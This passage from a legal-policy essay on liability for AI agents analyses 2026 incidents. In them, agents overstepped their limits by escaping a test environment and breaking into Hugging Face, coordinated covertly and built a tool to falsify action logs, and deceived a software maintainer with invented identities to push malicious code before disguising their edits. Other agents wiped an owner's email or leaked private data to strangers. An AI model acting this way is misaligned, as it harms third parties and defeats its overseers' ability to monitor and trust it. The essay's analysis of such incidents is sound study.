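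RedState also argues that heavy liability would discourage AI development while the United States is competing with China. Republican senators raised the same concern at a hearing on September 30, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Hawley replies that companies would train their agents more carefully if they were liable for the damage. Both effects are plausible, but neither side has offered evidence of their size. A standard of reasonable safeguards would at least cost careful companies less than a rule that made them pay for every break-in.

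News reports disagreed about the bill's status. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on October 1 that the senators had introduced it. A day later, LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they had announced plans to introduce it. On November 9, Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal. RedState thought it was unlikely to advance so late in this Congress, whose unfinished bills lapse in early January 2027.

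As introduced in February, the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would instead free developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms" if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that published both documents would therefore not be liable for critical harms caused by mere carelessness, though it might face prosecution under the Hawley–Murphy test.

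### When everyone took care

IMDA's group recognised that the break-in could have happened even if every party had taken reasonable care. A little arithmetic shows how. Suppose Y runs 10,000 simulated tasks before release, and the agent's chance of breaking into something is one in 100,000 per task. The probability that the tests reveal nothing is

$$(1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.90$$

Y would probably see a perfect record. If its customers then gave the agent a million tasks a month, there would be about ten break-ins in the first month. Herbosch (2025) observes in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI systems, like people, make imperfect decisions, so some harm is inevitable as their use grows.

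This defence doesn't last long, because after the first break-in Y knows what its agent can do. Reasonable care then requires Y to investigate, warn its customers and perhaps withdraw the agent. If Y keeps selling the same version, the victims in the second month have a much better claim. An agent that keeps changing itself may complicate this, since each new tool can create a new way to fail, but Y would by then know about that risk too.

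The first victims remain without compensation. Some members of the group thought that companies that release agents they know are unpredictable shouldn't escape liability by being careful. Others worried about open-ended claims and about treating careful companies the same as careless ones. To decide who should bear such a loss, IMDA suggests considering who benefits from the agent, what warnings people received, whether they reasonably relied on it, and who has insurance. Z's other customers got no benefit and no warning, and they had never heard of Alice's assistant, but under negligence law they still bear their own losses if nobody was careless.

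## What the incidents of 2026 show about operators' choices

In July 2026, agents that were stuck on a task broke into other people's systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test that OpenAI had meant to be isolated. Later that month, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. Earlier in the year, researchers had given six agents email accounts and invited colleagues to make the agents misbehave.

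After the incidents, the people in charge described their own settings in OpenAI's technical report of August, AISI's *Incident Report* and *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), so we can compare what they supplied with what the agents did with it.

| Incident | Human choices that supplied the means | What the agents chose | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | A shared software store with a shared login; safeguards off; tasks with no known solution; a model trained to persist | To contact one another, leave the test environment and break into another company | OpenAI, which explained the attack, shut the main model down and tightened its controls |
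| AISI's cyber test | Open internet access; developers' filters off; some faulty task instructions; no live monitoring | To invent identities and press a volunteer to accept malicious code | AISI, which explained what happened, contacted those affected and began changing its tests |
| The agent Ash in *Agents of Chaos* | Wide control of its computer; no tool for deleting a single email; no effective limit on who could give it orders | To wipe its owner's email setup to protect somebody else's secret | The owner, who reinstalled it |
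| The agent Jarvis in *Agents of Chaos* | Access to a whole mailbox, again without such a limit | To hand over full emails containing details it had refused to give separately | Nobody had to, because the researchers had invented the owner's details |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. For each task, OpenAI gave an agent a program with a known flaw and told the agent to capture a hidden piece of data using only that flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another, but they could install ordinary software from an internal store that ran on Artifactory, a JFrog product.

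Some agents found they could leave messages for one another in the store. They also found a way through it to the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they used login details that other people had left publicly exposed to get into Hugging Face. They ran commands on its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI invited Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and 700 in the attack.

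OpenAI trained the models, chose the tools and permissions, and set the tasks, although outsiders had written them. It was developer, operator and user at once, so the question is which of its own choices mattered. Four of them stand out:

- All the agents had the same login for the store. The first message board, in May, required no security flaw, because the agents could write notes with the access they already had.
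- No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as any other.
- The researchers switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because they wanted to measure what the models were capable of.
- About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents. During training, the model had sometimes earned rewards for getting around obstacles in ways OpenAI hadn't intended.

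None of these choices included an instruction to attack anyone. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway, partly to help the other agents. Of 533 agents that were on the board before the attack and still active during it, over 90% took part. They were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check whether they had captured the data by the permitted method, although OpenAI had never built that check. The instruction to use only one method, which was meant to stop agents from using others, therefore seems to have led many of them to look for ways to hide their methods.

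On authority, the case is easy. OpenAI's instructions excluded what the agents did, and nobody at OpenAI approved it. The case on reasonable care is much less favourable to the company, because it had several warnings:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the store as a message board and a route into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
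- On July 5, after the store had crashed, staff found that agents had gained an administrator's control over it. They rebuilt it with tighter access, and the tests resumed on July 7.
- On July 8, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. It also attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", meaning impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But OpenAI had supplied the tasks and made the models persistent, and agents had been messaging one another since May.

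A company could argue in its defense that the earlier break-ins affected only its own systems. But by July 7, OpenAI's staff knew that agents stuck on a task might take over a system they had no permission to control. *Hughes v Lord Advocate* suggests that the change of target wouldn't matter much if a court described the type of harm that broadly. The company could also argue that no single person knew everything, since the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't understood the significance of the message board. That may excuse those leaders, but it is a weaker excuse for the company, which decides how warnings reach the people who can act on them.

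OpenAI's repairs in early July focused on the tool. The company removed the shared login from new tests and blocked the weak points it had found, but the unsolvable tasks were still in the test when it resumed. Agents given those tasks had the same reason as before to look for another way, and one day later some had found it. Blocking only the route an agent used last time works only if the agent can't find another.

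OpenAI has since introduced monitoring that reads the agents' recorded reasoning, and says it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This supports the claim that an available precaution would have made a difference. But the alert of June 27 also reached someone, who let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This addresses the failure to act on an alert more directly than the monitoring does.

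The other parties contributed less. JFrog's product had flaws that nobody knew about, and it wasn't specifically designed to prevent its users from communicating through it. OpenAI ran the software itself and decided to let thousands of supposedly isolated agents share it, so JFrog has a good defence for the message board and a weaker one for the flaws. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog and helped test the repairs. Hugging Face also had weaknesses, and some of its users had left their login details in public. Like the cloud provider Z in Alice's case, Hugging Face could face an argument about contributory negligence.

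OpenAI told Hugging Face about the incident on July 20 and the public the next day. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved. It has since restricted network access for its research systems and extended its monitoring. These steps fall under the fifth sense of responsibility, explanation and repair. They don't establish whether anyone at OpenAI was to blame or owes compensation. The nonprofit's lawsuit against OpenAI in California may lead a court to consider liability.

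The public also knows much more about the agents' choices than about the humans' choices. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents at work. They could see the prompts and tasks, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, and the company's response to the warnings. They also couldn't run the main model, and they relied for most of the reading on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. So almost all the evidence about the company's decisions in May, June and early July, which matter most for negligence, comes from OpenAI itself.

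### Fake identities on GitHub

In AISI's case, different parties held roles that OpenAI combined. AISI was the operator, Anthropic and OpenAI had developed the models that misbehaved, and the people targeted had nothing to do with the test. The test placed an agent in simulated computer networks, where it had to find protected data. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations.

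In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

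AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not have to break out of anything. In the terms used earlier, they had permission to write to strangers but no authority to do so. OpenAI says in its own account of the tests that the instructions listed which systems were in and out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI also admits that it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because this hadn't seemed necessary with models that developers had trained to behave well.

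That assumption wasn't absurd, since an employer doesn't tell a new clerk not to invent a colleague. But an operator that deliberately switches off a developer's filters has less reason to rely on the developer's other precautions. AISI says that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. The decision was reasonable at first, but leaving it in place without review became careless.

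Some task instructions were also faulty and led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to leave the intended task to succeed. But in other runs, an agent behaved the same way with correct instructions. Monitoring was also weak, since the unsanctioned actions began on July 25 and AISI noticed them on July 28 only because its general security system flagged unusual traffic. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour.

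AISI disclosed its mistakes, worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, and contacted the people affected. It now requires a reason for granting internet access, and it is adding live monitoring and a check that each task has a solution. It also plans an outside review by METR. The developers had agreed to let AISI disable their filters, so they had a small part in the result, but they didn't give the agents internet access or write the faulty instructions.

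Anthropic's models also broke into three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A misconfiguration helps explain a breach but doesn't settle who is responsible, because a person made the error and someone else may have had a duty to check for it. If a developer hires an outside company to run such a test, the company controls the settings. The developer still decides whether to hand over a model with its safeguards off, and can first ask for proof that the test network is closed.

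### Agents that obeyed the wrong people

In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers tried to make six AI agents fail. The agents ran for two weeks on OpenClaw, each on its own isolated virtual computer. They had email accounts, a chat service, persistent memory and the ability to run commands, with no restrictions on how they used their tools. They could also rewrite their own instructions. The harm fell mainly on the agents' owners, the paper's term for the people who set them up and controlled them.

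A researcher who did not own Ash asked it to keep a secret, then to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting an email. After several exchanges, it offered to reset the whole email account, asked her to confirm, and went ahead. Ash's owner could not use his email until he reinstalled it. The reset affected only the copy on Ash's computer, so the original email, including the secret, remained with the email provider.

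Ash asked for approval before a drastic step, as many safety guidelines recommend, but it asked somebody who had no authority to give it. An approval step protects an owner only if the software checks who is approving. Ash would have had no need to consider wiping the account if it had been given a tool that could delete one message, so having fewer tools didn't make it safer.

Another researcher persuaded the agent Ash that he urgently needed some information. Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. The agent Jarvis refused to tell a stranger the Social Security number in one of its owner's emails, but when the stranger asked for the emails themselves, it sent them with the number and bank details included. Presumably the direct request was easier to recognize as suspicious. An owner who had tested only that request would have thought the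 number was safe.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, for which one example is enough, and did not try to measure how often they do. The agents also resisted some attempts, including a request to help send emails under a false name. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Ash and Jarvis were both Kimi agents, but this is weak evidence about which model is safer, because the researchers improvised their attacks and the two groups of agents had different owners and faced different requests.

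The paper describes accountability, delegated authority and responsibility for later harm as unresolved questions that lawyers and policymakers urgently need to consider. It uses "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions, so it doesn't treat the agent as a candidate. In the Jarvis case, for instance, it leaves open whether the person who requested the emails is responsible or whoever built the agent without enough safeguards.

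When a stranger tricks an agent into revealing a bank account number, both the stranger and the agent's owner can be responsible. The stranger may well count as an intervening actor. But if the owner was supposed to protect the mailbox from strangers, this is exactly the risk that made it careless to leave the agent unprotected. The owner can blame the stranger for his own loss and still owe something to a friend whose private letter was in the same mailbox. The makers of OpenClaw also share responsibility if the owner reasonably expected the software to distinguish his orders from anyone else's.

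### Separating the model from the configuration

A harm like these depends on both the model and its configuration, meaning the tools, permissions, instructions, tasks and safeguards around it. Investigators can separate them in the same way as in the replays of the surveyors' case. Changing only the model shows how much the choice of model matters in that setting, and changing only one setting shows what the operator could have prevented. The tests of 2026 mostly changed the model, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part in four of them:

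| Test | What the testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber evaluations | Attempts to cheat by out-of-scope or forbidden means | 12.6% of runs | Claude Mythos Preview, 7.8% |
| AISI's runs on the live internet | Runs with at least one unsanctioned action | 1 of 35 | Mythos 5, 9 of 43 |
| AISI's simulated internet | Completed attacks on out-of-scope targets through their software supply | 6.3% of runs | GPT-6 Astra, 29.2% |
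| OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident | Going beyond the authorized target | 48.2% | GPT-6 Astra, 0.0% |

The first row comes from Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), which also reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. That makes it hard to blame the whole problem on one developer's training.

In the second row, Mythos 5 looks much worse than Sol. If the runs had been independent, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 50. But they weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and public instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Those later runs can't be counted as separate evidence about the model. AISI says most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Comparing 17 actions with two is even less informative than comparing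 runs, because it counts an invented identity the same as Sol's failed attempt to make a test server reachable from outside.

The other five models shared the remaining 44 runs, an average of about nine each. A model that misbehaved in a fifth of its runs would have about a 13% chance of no incidents in nine runs ($0.8^9 \approx 0.13$), so the five models' clean records are weak evidence of safety.

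The figures from the attack on Hugging Face have a similar problem. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and about 5% on Sol, but to compare the two models' tendencies, we would also need to know how many agents OpenAI had launched on each. If 95% of all the agents had run on the internal model, then agents on both models would have joined the attack at the same rate.

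The last two rows compare the same two models, with opposite results. The AISI figures appear in The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), which reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's filters off. In OpenAI's test, Sol went too far in almost half the cases and Astra in none. Socket, a security company, complains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings, although the more detailed document published with it included them.

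Both results could be right. AISI counted completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness, so a weaker model might try as often and fail. OpenAI's test measures whether a model leaves its assigned target when the task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI built this test after the Hugging Face incident and also changed how it trained Astra, so Astra may have learned to handle that situation without becoming equally careful elsewhere. The safeguards may also have differed. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, says that Sol's 48.2% came from runs without the safeguards that ordinary customers get. If Astra was tested with them, the safeguards could account for some of the difference between the two models.

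OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as better at staying within its authorized scope. An operator shouldn't assume this holds in every office. The surveyors' manager would learn more from a test in which an agent has a confidential letter and an email account, and deals with a debtor who can't pay.

Evidence from changing the configuration is scarcer but more useful for judging operators. OpenAI reran tasks from its test with the instructions and surrounding software that customers use, instead of the sparse instructions it had given its research models. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so we don't know which made the difference. It also doesn't name the model it tested, and it has an interest in showing its commercial products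 are safe.

Even taken at face value, the result doesn't mean that the configuration was 99% responsible. If the attack needed both a persistent model and a permissive set-up, changing either one would have prevented it. Each would then be fully responsible under Chockler and Halpern's measure, as each party was in the surveyors' case. The result does show that OpenAI already had an effective precaution, but using it would have defeated part of the purpose of the test, which was to find out what the models could do without restraint. A properly closed network would interfere less with such a test.

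A hundredfold reduction might also be too small when an operator runs very many agents. It would turn 700 attackers into seven, but seven might have been enough, because one agent posted the exposed logins for all the others to use.

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board if they were allowed to reason for longer or had harder tasks. The effect of harder tasks fits the other incidents. Some of AISI's agents had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible, and Ash had to delete an email without a tool for deleting emails. The builder was short of cash, so the surveyors' bookkeeper had unknowingly set a task that the agent probably couldn't complete by ordinary means, and the agent looked for somebody else's money.

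Operators could therefore take the simple precaution of telling the agent that reporting failure is acceptable, giving it an easy way to do so, and limiting how long it keeps trying. None of the incidents tested this, and the instruction alone might not work, since OpenAI's agents also ignored a clear instruction about methods. A time limit that the scaffolding enforces would be more reliable.

### How far the agents changed themselves

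In most of the incidents, agents used supplied tools in unexpected ways. OpenAI's agents turned a software store into a message board, AISI's used an internet connection meant for downloads to approach strangers, and Jarvis sent emails from a mailbox it was supposed to manage. None of these agents had to improve itself to do this. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could rewrite their own instructions, but they rarely pursued longer plans without detailed human direction. The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer may be a better example of self-modification, if its operator is right that it rewrote its own personality file.

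Two processes in the Hugging Face case resembled self-improvement, and one of them was training. In a later review, OpenAI found that the model had probed its surroundings for forbidden routes increasingly often during one of its training runs, after some of these attempts had earned rewards. This fits the process that Shao and colleagues describe. But OpenAI ran the training and chose the rewards, so it has no more excuse than the developer of an ordinary model would have.

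The other process took place on the message board, where agents posted tools they had written and improved one another's versions. One group developed a way to falsify the record of an agent's actions, and about 7% of the agents whose records the investigators examined used it, apparently only in small trials. Each agent stopped when its run ended, but its tools and discoveries stayed on the board for the next one, so the group could become more capable without any individual agent changing permanently.

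The improvements outlasted the model. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left in the software store and used it to regain an administrator's control. Comparing that model's own tools and memory before and after its installation would have revealed no change that explained this. An operator who replaces a model or restores an earlier version of an agent therefore also has to clear out what earlier agents left in shared folders, accounts and services. AISI's later agents likewise picked up accounts that an earlier one had left on GitHub. Because AISI did not own GitHub, it could clean up there only with GitHub's help.

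## Liability without fault for an agent that has changed since it was supplied

In the incidents of 2026, somebody had ignored a warning or left a risky setting in place. Negligence law gives victims much less help when everyone was careful, because the first people a well-tested agent harms may have no careless company to sue.

Under strict liability, a company must compensate people harmed by its product whether or not it was careless. The usual argument for this is that the company chose to sell the product, profits from it, and can spread the cost of accidents over all its customers by charging slightly more. Some members of IMDA's group also liked strict liability because victims would no longer have to trace a fault through training, system design and deployment.

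The most common form of liability without fault is product liability. Traditionally, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the product was sound when it left the factory. This defence makes sense for a kettle, which changes little after the sale except by wearing out. It is a problem for self-improving agents because an agent may have new tools, memories and instructions by the time it harms someone, so its maker can argue that the agent that caused the harm is not the one it sold.

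### What counts as a defective product

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*.

Software is a product under the Directive, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. The company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells somebody else's agent under its own name. A component is anything integrated into the product or connected with it, including a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions. An agent's model is therefore a component, and an email or payment service can be one too if the agent's maker supplied it or agreed to the connection.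 The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product. But a tool that safely does what it was designed to do usually isn't defective, so its supplier is unlikely to be liable.

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect. Strict liability therefore doesn't make a manufacturer pay for every harm. For example, someone who cuts himself on an ordinary kitchen knife has no claim. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, which other products they will use with it, and "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features". Listing every possible danger in a warning doesn't make a defective product safe.

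Nobody has settled how often an agent may fail before it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Under the preamble to the Directive, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Read literally, this would make nearly any unexpected behaviour that causes harm a defect. A preamble guides the interpretation of a directive but can't override its articles, so a court may still ask whether an agent with a failure rate of one in 100,000 was unacceptably unsafe. That question closely resembles the one about reasonable care, except that the court judges the product rather than its makers.

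The biggest limit concerns what victims can recover:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination, if they stand alone |
| Damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for work | Damage to property used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted private data | Leaked data, and any data used for work |
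| Losses of human beings | Losses of companies |

The builder whose surveyors' agent exposed his letter would get nothing under these rules, because they do not cover the loss of a contract or of privacy. Neither would Hugging Face, because it is a company. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says, in discussing JPMorgan, that a firm that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

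Victims of financial loss can still sue under national negligence or contract law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, as part of renewed calls for legislation. The Parliament is divided, and a Green member who favours new rules said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

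### Defects that appear after the sale

The Directive keeps the traditional defence that the defect didn't exist when the manufacturer supplied the product, but removes it for much software. A manufacturer can't use the defence if the defect comes from any of the following and this was within its control:

- software, including updates;
- a connected digital service;
- a lack of updates needed for safety;
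- a substantial modification of the product.

A manufacturer has control if it makes or agrees to a change, or if it can still update the product. A vendor that hosts its agent in the cloud can nearly always update it, so the vendor can't defend itself by saying that the agent was harmless when supplied and only later learned harmful behavior.

If the ability to send updates is enough to establish control under the second half of that definition, then everything a customer does to a cloud agent is within the vendor's control, even if the vendor never heard about it. But according to the preamble, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. Courts will probably have to ask whether the manufacturer agreed to the particular change.

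Whoever substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. European safety law for consumer products has a similar rule, as Legal 500's *The General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR) In Practice* (2026) notes. Where safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial under the Directive if it passes two tests:

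1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee this.
2. It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

A vendor gains little by writing in its risk assessment that the agent will make its own tools. Foreseeing this change only stops it from counting as a substantial modification. The agent then remains the vendor's original product, and a court deciding whether it was defective will consider its ability to acquire new features. A vendor that didn't foresee the change is hardly better off if the agent was still within its control.

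According to the preamble, when an AI system substantially modifies itself by continuing to learn, the law treats the modified system as supplied at the moment of the change. People normally lose their claims ten years after a product goes on the market, and a substantial modification restarts that period. By the same reasoning, an agent sold in 2025 could come under the new rules if it changes substantially in 2027, although no court has decided this.

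A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the product was within its control. Member states may abolish this defence for certain products. The defence is weak for a vendor whose agent reuses its own tools unsafely, because Shao and colleagues described that failure in 2025. The vendor also has to keep up with new research for as long as it can update the agent.

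### Evidence and national laws

The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The Directive eases this burden in three ways. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose its evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, such as a legal duty to keep logs. And if the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the injured person need only show that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely, without explaining how the AI works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

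These rules only partly solve the problem of an agent that has changed since the accident. If the vendor never saved the agent's earlier state, the injured person may have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty, and would still have to show that a defect was likely.

Member states have to pass their own laws to carry out a directive. On November 3, 2026, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* listed Hungary and Croatia as finished, 12 countries as having started, and 13, including France and Spain, as having reported no significant progress. The list leaves out a German act of October 27, so at least three countries had new laws by November 3. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the Directive against a private company and has to rely on the older national law.

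National laws also differ. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test of difficulty, which makes the presumption easier to get. Germany lets courts order disclosure from third parties as well as defendants, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains. This matters for agents because the decisive log may belong to a model developer or tool supplier whom nobody has sued. But if a third party refuses to disclose, the court doesn't presume a defect.

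The old and new rules will operate side by side for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, proposed on October 8 to treat software and AI as products too. The Law Commission's final recommendations are due in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

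### The AI Act's rules on change

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties but doesn't decide who pays compensation. Most of the duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and essential services. The company that must meet them is normally the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. A business that uses the system is a *deployer* and has fewer duties.

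Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider then has to repeat the assessment.

For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider fixes them in advance and describes them in the assessment and the technical documentation. A provider could plausibly do this for an agent that adjusts its estimates of how long visits take, within stated limits. I doubt that "the agent may write any tool it finds useful" would qualify, because an assessor couldn't work out from it what will change. To get this exemption for self-written tools, a provider would have to set limits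 that someone can check, for example that new tools can read a calendar but can't send messages or delete records.

A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name on the system;
- substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of the changed system, but normally has to give the new provider the information and technical access it needs. The original provider has no such duty if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

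The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with each company that supplies tools, services or components for it, setting out the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Publishers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

An agent that picks tools from a public registry while it works can't sign a contract with each supplier, so its provider has to either restrict it to suppliers that have already signed or let it use free tools that need no agreement. The Directive also exempts people who publish free software outside a business. Publishers are therefore least likely to pay for defects in the tools an agent can adopt with the least paperwork. Neither law leaves this risk entirely to the victim, since a company that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in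 that software.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, a 2026 regulation known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, for standalone software and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, an injured person can't cite a breach of those duties as a reason to presume a defect.

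### One agent under both laws

Suppose that a vendor in Germany starts selling an agent to home-care companies in January 2028, when both laws apply to it. The agent arranges carers' visits by postcode and answers routine messages. The vendor hosts it in the cloud and can update it. One care company then makes a change to the agent, and the agent makes two more:

| Stage | Maker under the Directive | Provider under the AI Act |
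|---|---|---|
| The agent as sold | The vendor | The vendor, but the system isn't high-risk |
| The company connects its emergency alarm line and lets the agent decide whom an ambulance crew should reach first | The company, or the vendor if it agreed to the connection | The company, because setting priorities for emergency services is high-risk |
| The agent installs free software that turns voice messages into text | The company, probably together with the vendor | The company, which may need a new assessment |
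| The agent writes a script that moves frequent callers down the list | The company, probably together with the vendor | The company, which may need a new assessment |

An 84-year-old client falls and breaks her hip. She presses her alarm and leaves a message, but nobody comes for nine hours, and the delay makes the injury much worse. The Directive covers her because she is a human being with a physical injury.

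If the decision to connect the alarm line caused the harm, the care company would find it hard to avoid liability, because it gave the agent a new and more dangerous purpose that the vendor hadn't foreseen. The vendor doesn't become responsible merely because the agent could connect to any telephone system, but that would change if the vendor had listed the alarm line among the agent's features. The company could object that it only used the agent and never sold it, but using the modified agent in its business probably counts as putting a new product into service. A daughter who made the same change at home for her mother would not be a manufacturer, because she wouldn't be running a business.

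The case is harder if the message disappeared because the free software couldn't process the client's dialect. The software's publisher is exempt if she gave it away outside any business. The vendor can argue that it only made installation possible, but its own product searched for the software, chose it and installed it, which is different from providing an interface for customers to add software themselves. Even if the vendor wins that argument, an agent that installs unsuitable software without testing it may itself be defective. The vendor might have a stronger case if it had delivered the agent with installation switched off and the care company had turned it on.

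The agent wrote the script itself, so there is no supplier to consider. It had noticed that people who call often usually want to chat, and the client called often. Both laws make a *person* who substantially modifies a product liable for it, and no person wrote the script. I think the vendor still counts as the maker of this version under the Directive, at least for a cloud agent, because the vendor designed the agent to change and can still update it. The care company, which modified the agent and put it into service, is also liable unless it proves that the defect lies in a part its modification didn't affect. The script ranked emergency calls only because the company had connected the alarm line, which weakens any argument that script-writing was such a part.

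If the care company had never connected the line, the vendor would be the only manufacturer at every stage, apart from any component suppliers. The client might have no one to hold liable without fault if the care company had instead downloaded the whole agent free from a hobbyist who sends no updates. The hobbyist is exempt, so the client would need to persuade the court that the company became the manufacturer when it assembled the agent for its own use. If a private person had assembled it, the client could claim only in negligence.

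### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. It isn't law, and it will lapse in early January 2027 if it is still unfinished.

The bill would make a developer strictly liable for harm from an AI system that was unreasonably dangerous when it was sold, even if the developer had taken all possible care. It defines harm more broadly than the Directive does and includes financial and reputational injury, so the builder could sue over his lost contract.

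A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modifies the system, or if it intentionally misuses the system and the misuse causes the harm. Otherwise, a court would have to release the deployer from the case, as long as the victim can sue the developer and the developer can pay. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to take its place.

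The bill defines a substantial modification as a *deliberate* change by a deployer that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters the system's purpose, function or design. A script that the agent wrote by itself doesn't fit this definition, so the developer couldn't use it to shift liability to the surveyors or the care company. The bill also counts unexpected skills and behaviours as part of a system's design. But strict liability would depend on the system's condition at the time of sale. The developer could argue that the dangerous script didn't exist then, and the victim would have to reply that the agent already had the ability to write such scripts. The Directive is clearer on this point because it expressly covers defects that arise later.

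Under the Directive, a company can't use contract terms to avoid paying a victim. The bill would void clauses that waive a deployer's rights against the developer or unreasonably limit liability. This would weaken provider terms that leave all responsibility with the customer.

### Reservoirs and dogs

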